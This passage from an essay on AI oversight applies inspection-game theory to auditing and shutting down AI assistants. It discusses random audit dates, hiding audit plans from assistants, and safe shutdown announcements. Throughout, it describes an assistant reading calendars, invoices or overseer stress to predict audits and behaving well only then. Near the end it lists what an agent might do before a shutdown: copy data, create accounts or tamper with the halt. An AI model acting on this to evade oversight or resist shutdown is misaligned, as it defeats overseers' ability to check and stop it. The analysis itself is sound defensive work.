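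The table also shows what happens if the inspector doesn't know about the detector and keeps coming on 10% of days.

| Sensitivity / false-alarm rate | Inspection rate needed | Days with good behaviour at a 10% rate | Inspections at a 10% rate that find good behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 54% / 46% | 11.5% | 47% | 54% |
| 80% / 20% | 31% | 26% | 80% |
| 95% / 5% | 68% | 14% | 95% |
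| Date known | 100% | 10% | 100% |

With the 80%/20% detector, the party behaves well on only 26% of days, but 80% of inspections find nothing wrong. If it knows the dates, every inspection finds good behaviour, just as it would if the inspections had worked perfectly, so a clean record can't show that the dates stayed secret.

The weak detector does surprising damage at a 10% inspection rate, but only because 10% is the bare minimum. Raising the rate by 1.5 percentage points solves the problem. For a detector as good as 80%/20%, the inspector would have to triple the number of inspections or quadruple the penalty for being caught.

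Low precision gives the inspector little protection here, because a false alarm costs the inspected party only a day of unnecessary good behaviour.

Very few signals in the research on stress and lying come close to 80%/20% as signs of a coming audit. In the earlier invented example, an overseer was stressed on 45% of days just before an audit and on 30% of other days. If an assistant always knew whether this overseer was stressed, the required rate would rise only from 10% to about 12.4%. A calendar that the assistant can read belongs in the last row of the table.

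### When the inspected party can count

In Dresher's original game, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer period, and the inspected party can count them. Suppose, as with an annual audit, there is one inspection a year, which can come in any quarter. The inspected party wants to commit one violation, again worth 1 if missed and −9 if caught. By von Stengel's formula, the inspector's best plan is to inspect with a probability of 1/13 in each of the first three quarters and 10/13 in the last.

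The inspector waits because an early inspection leaves the violator free of risk for the rest of the year. Even with the best plan, the violator gains 3/13 on average. Real nursing homes did something similar when they cut back after an inspection.

A separate draw each quarter, with a 10% chance of an inspection whatever happened before, would eliminate that gain. It would also need fewer inspections, averaging 0.4 a year instead of one. However, the inspector would have to be able to inspect a second time in the same year if the draw required it, and about two years in three would have no inspection.

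That would be acceptable if audits were only meant to deter, but overseers also audit AI systems to find faults the systems aren't hiding. They could set a maximum gap between audits, but the date would become predictable as the limit approached, as with the 15-month limit for nursing homes. Drawing audit dates at a higher rate avoids that problem but costs more.

### Keeping a plan from an AI system

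The game assumes that the inspected party prefers to break the rules and fears the penalty. Some AI systems may not want to break any rules, and it is unclear whether retraining or a loss of permissions works as a penalty for those that do. If it does, the penalty would have to be large when audits are rare. With one audit in 200 sessions, it would have to be 199 times as large as the gain from a successful violation. The game is therefore more useful for comparing leaks than for choosing an exact audit rate.

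The most useful measure is probably to keep the plan out of files, mail and calendars that the assistant can read, for example by using a separate account, because a written date is close to a perfect signal. Overseers also have to consider indirect traces, such as an auditor's invoice, a room booking, or a request to change the assistant's permissions on Friday. Entries that are the same every week don't reveal which weeks have an audit, so a team could reserve an hour every Thursday and decide that morning whether to use it.

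The main drawback is that the assistant becomes less helpful. It can't find a time for a meeting that is hidden from it, and it may schedule a major release for the day of the audit. People with disabilities who rely on it to read their mail aloud or manage their calendar would need another tool for the restricted account. Separate accounts also create work for everyone else, and someone will eventually put a message in the wrong one.

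Drawing audit dates at random removes the clue that nursing homes used, the time since the last inspection. If the draw takes place on the day of the audit, no date can leak beforehand. The draw has to happen where the system can't access it, and the audit has to begin without a visible warning, such as a new user logging in an hour earlier to prepare. Auditors also have to be available at short notice, and some audits will come at a bad time. A model may still recognise an audit if the task looks like a test, so random dates work best with audits of finished or ordinary work.

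Random dates are less useful for a shutdown than for an inspection. An organisation may need to end a service when a contract expires, and the system may be able to look up the contract. A shutdown also happens only once, so choosing its date at random can't deter anything.

The next measure is to keep the plan from the people who work with the system. Someone who knows about an audit can reveal it by accident, for instance by asking the assistant to tidy up its files before Thursday. They may also reveal it on purpose, since a team that built or depends on an AI system may want it to pass its audit, just as managers at Upper Big Branch wanted the mine to pass its inspections. An audit planned in what Gaube and colleagues call the compliance layer doesn't always need to involve the people who use the system every day.

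Overseers may also find not knowing easier than keeping a secret. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseers of AI agents already have too much to follow, and that many stop paying close attention to what they approve. Having to watch their own words would add to that load.

The people who use a system know the most about it, so auditors who don't tell them about an audit lose their advice on where to look. Users may also mistake the audit for an attack and block it, or resent not being told. At least one person on the team should have a way to check that an audit is real once it has started.

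Withholding camera, microphone and typing data that the system doesn't need probably helps least, because these signals reveal so little about a plan. Some of this data is easy to withhold, though, so it can make sense to do that before taking more useful measures. Few assistants need to know how long someone held down each key, for example, so an organisation can stop collecting keystroke timing even if the benefit is tiny.

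Cameras and microphones are harder to give up. Some people can't type and depend on dictation, while others control a computer with their eyes or use an assistant that describes what a camera sees. A program on the user's device can preserve most of this function by turning speech into text or eye movements into clicks and passing only the result to the assistant. But an assistant that interprets sign language or describes a room to a blind person needs the video itself. For these users, the loss would usually outweigh the small gain in secrecy.

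All four measures also make it harder to be candid with the assistant. An overseer who has to avoid certain subjects may give it less background than it needs, and missing context was already among the most common reasons for interrupting Claude Code. An overseer may also have to lie if the assistant asks a direct question. Overseers can avoid this by always saying that they don't discuss audit dates, whether or not an audit is coming. That answer is honest and gives the assistant no information about the next audit.

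### When an announced shutdown is safe

There is a good case for telling an assistant about a shutdown in advance. With a week's notice, it can finish or undo a database migration, list the jobs it is running and write instructions for whoever takes over. Stopping it without warning halfway through the migration might do more damage than the assistant would have done during that week. The assistant could also learn of a secret shutdown without anyone noticing, and a shutdown that depends on surprise may then fail.

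The alternative is to make sure that stopping the model doesn't depend on what it knows. Suppose a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, whatever the model does. That system would stop a model that had known about the order for a week just as surely as one that hadn't, so the model would gain nothing by watching its overseer for signs of the decision.

However, an agent could run many commands in the 35 seconds before the halt took effect, and an announcement would give it far longer. The halt mechanism doesn't limit what the agent does during the notice period, when it might copy data, create a new account or interfere with the mechanism itself. A central halt also covers only jobs that run on the central system. A company that uses an assistant across several suppliers' services, or runs downloaded models on many machines, may have nothing comparable.

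An organisation could deal with the notice period by first removing the assistant's ability to send data out, create accounts or change its own permissions, then testing the halt, and only then announcing the shutdown. The assistant could still write its handover notes. If the organisation can't remove those permissions or hasn't tested the halt, it has more reason to keep the date private and even more reason to fix the halt mechanism.

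Surprise matters more in an audit of current behaviour than in an audit of past work, because the auditors want to see what the system does when it doesn't expect them. Auditors can announce an audit of past work if the system can't alter the record. The miners at Upper Big Branch could correct the airflow in the hour before an inspector reached them, but they couldn't have changed the previous week's readings if an independent monitor had already sent those readings to the surface.
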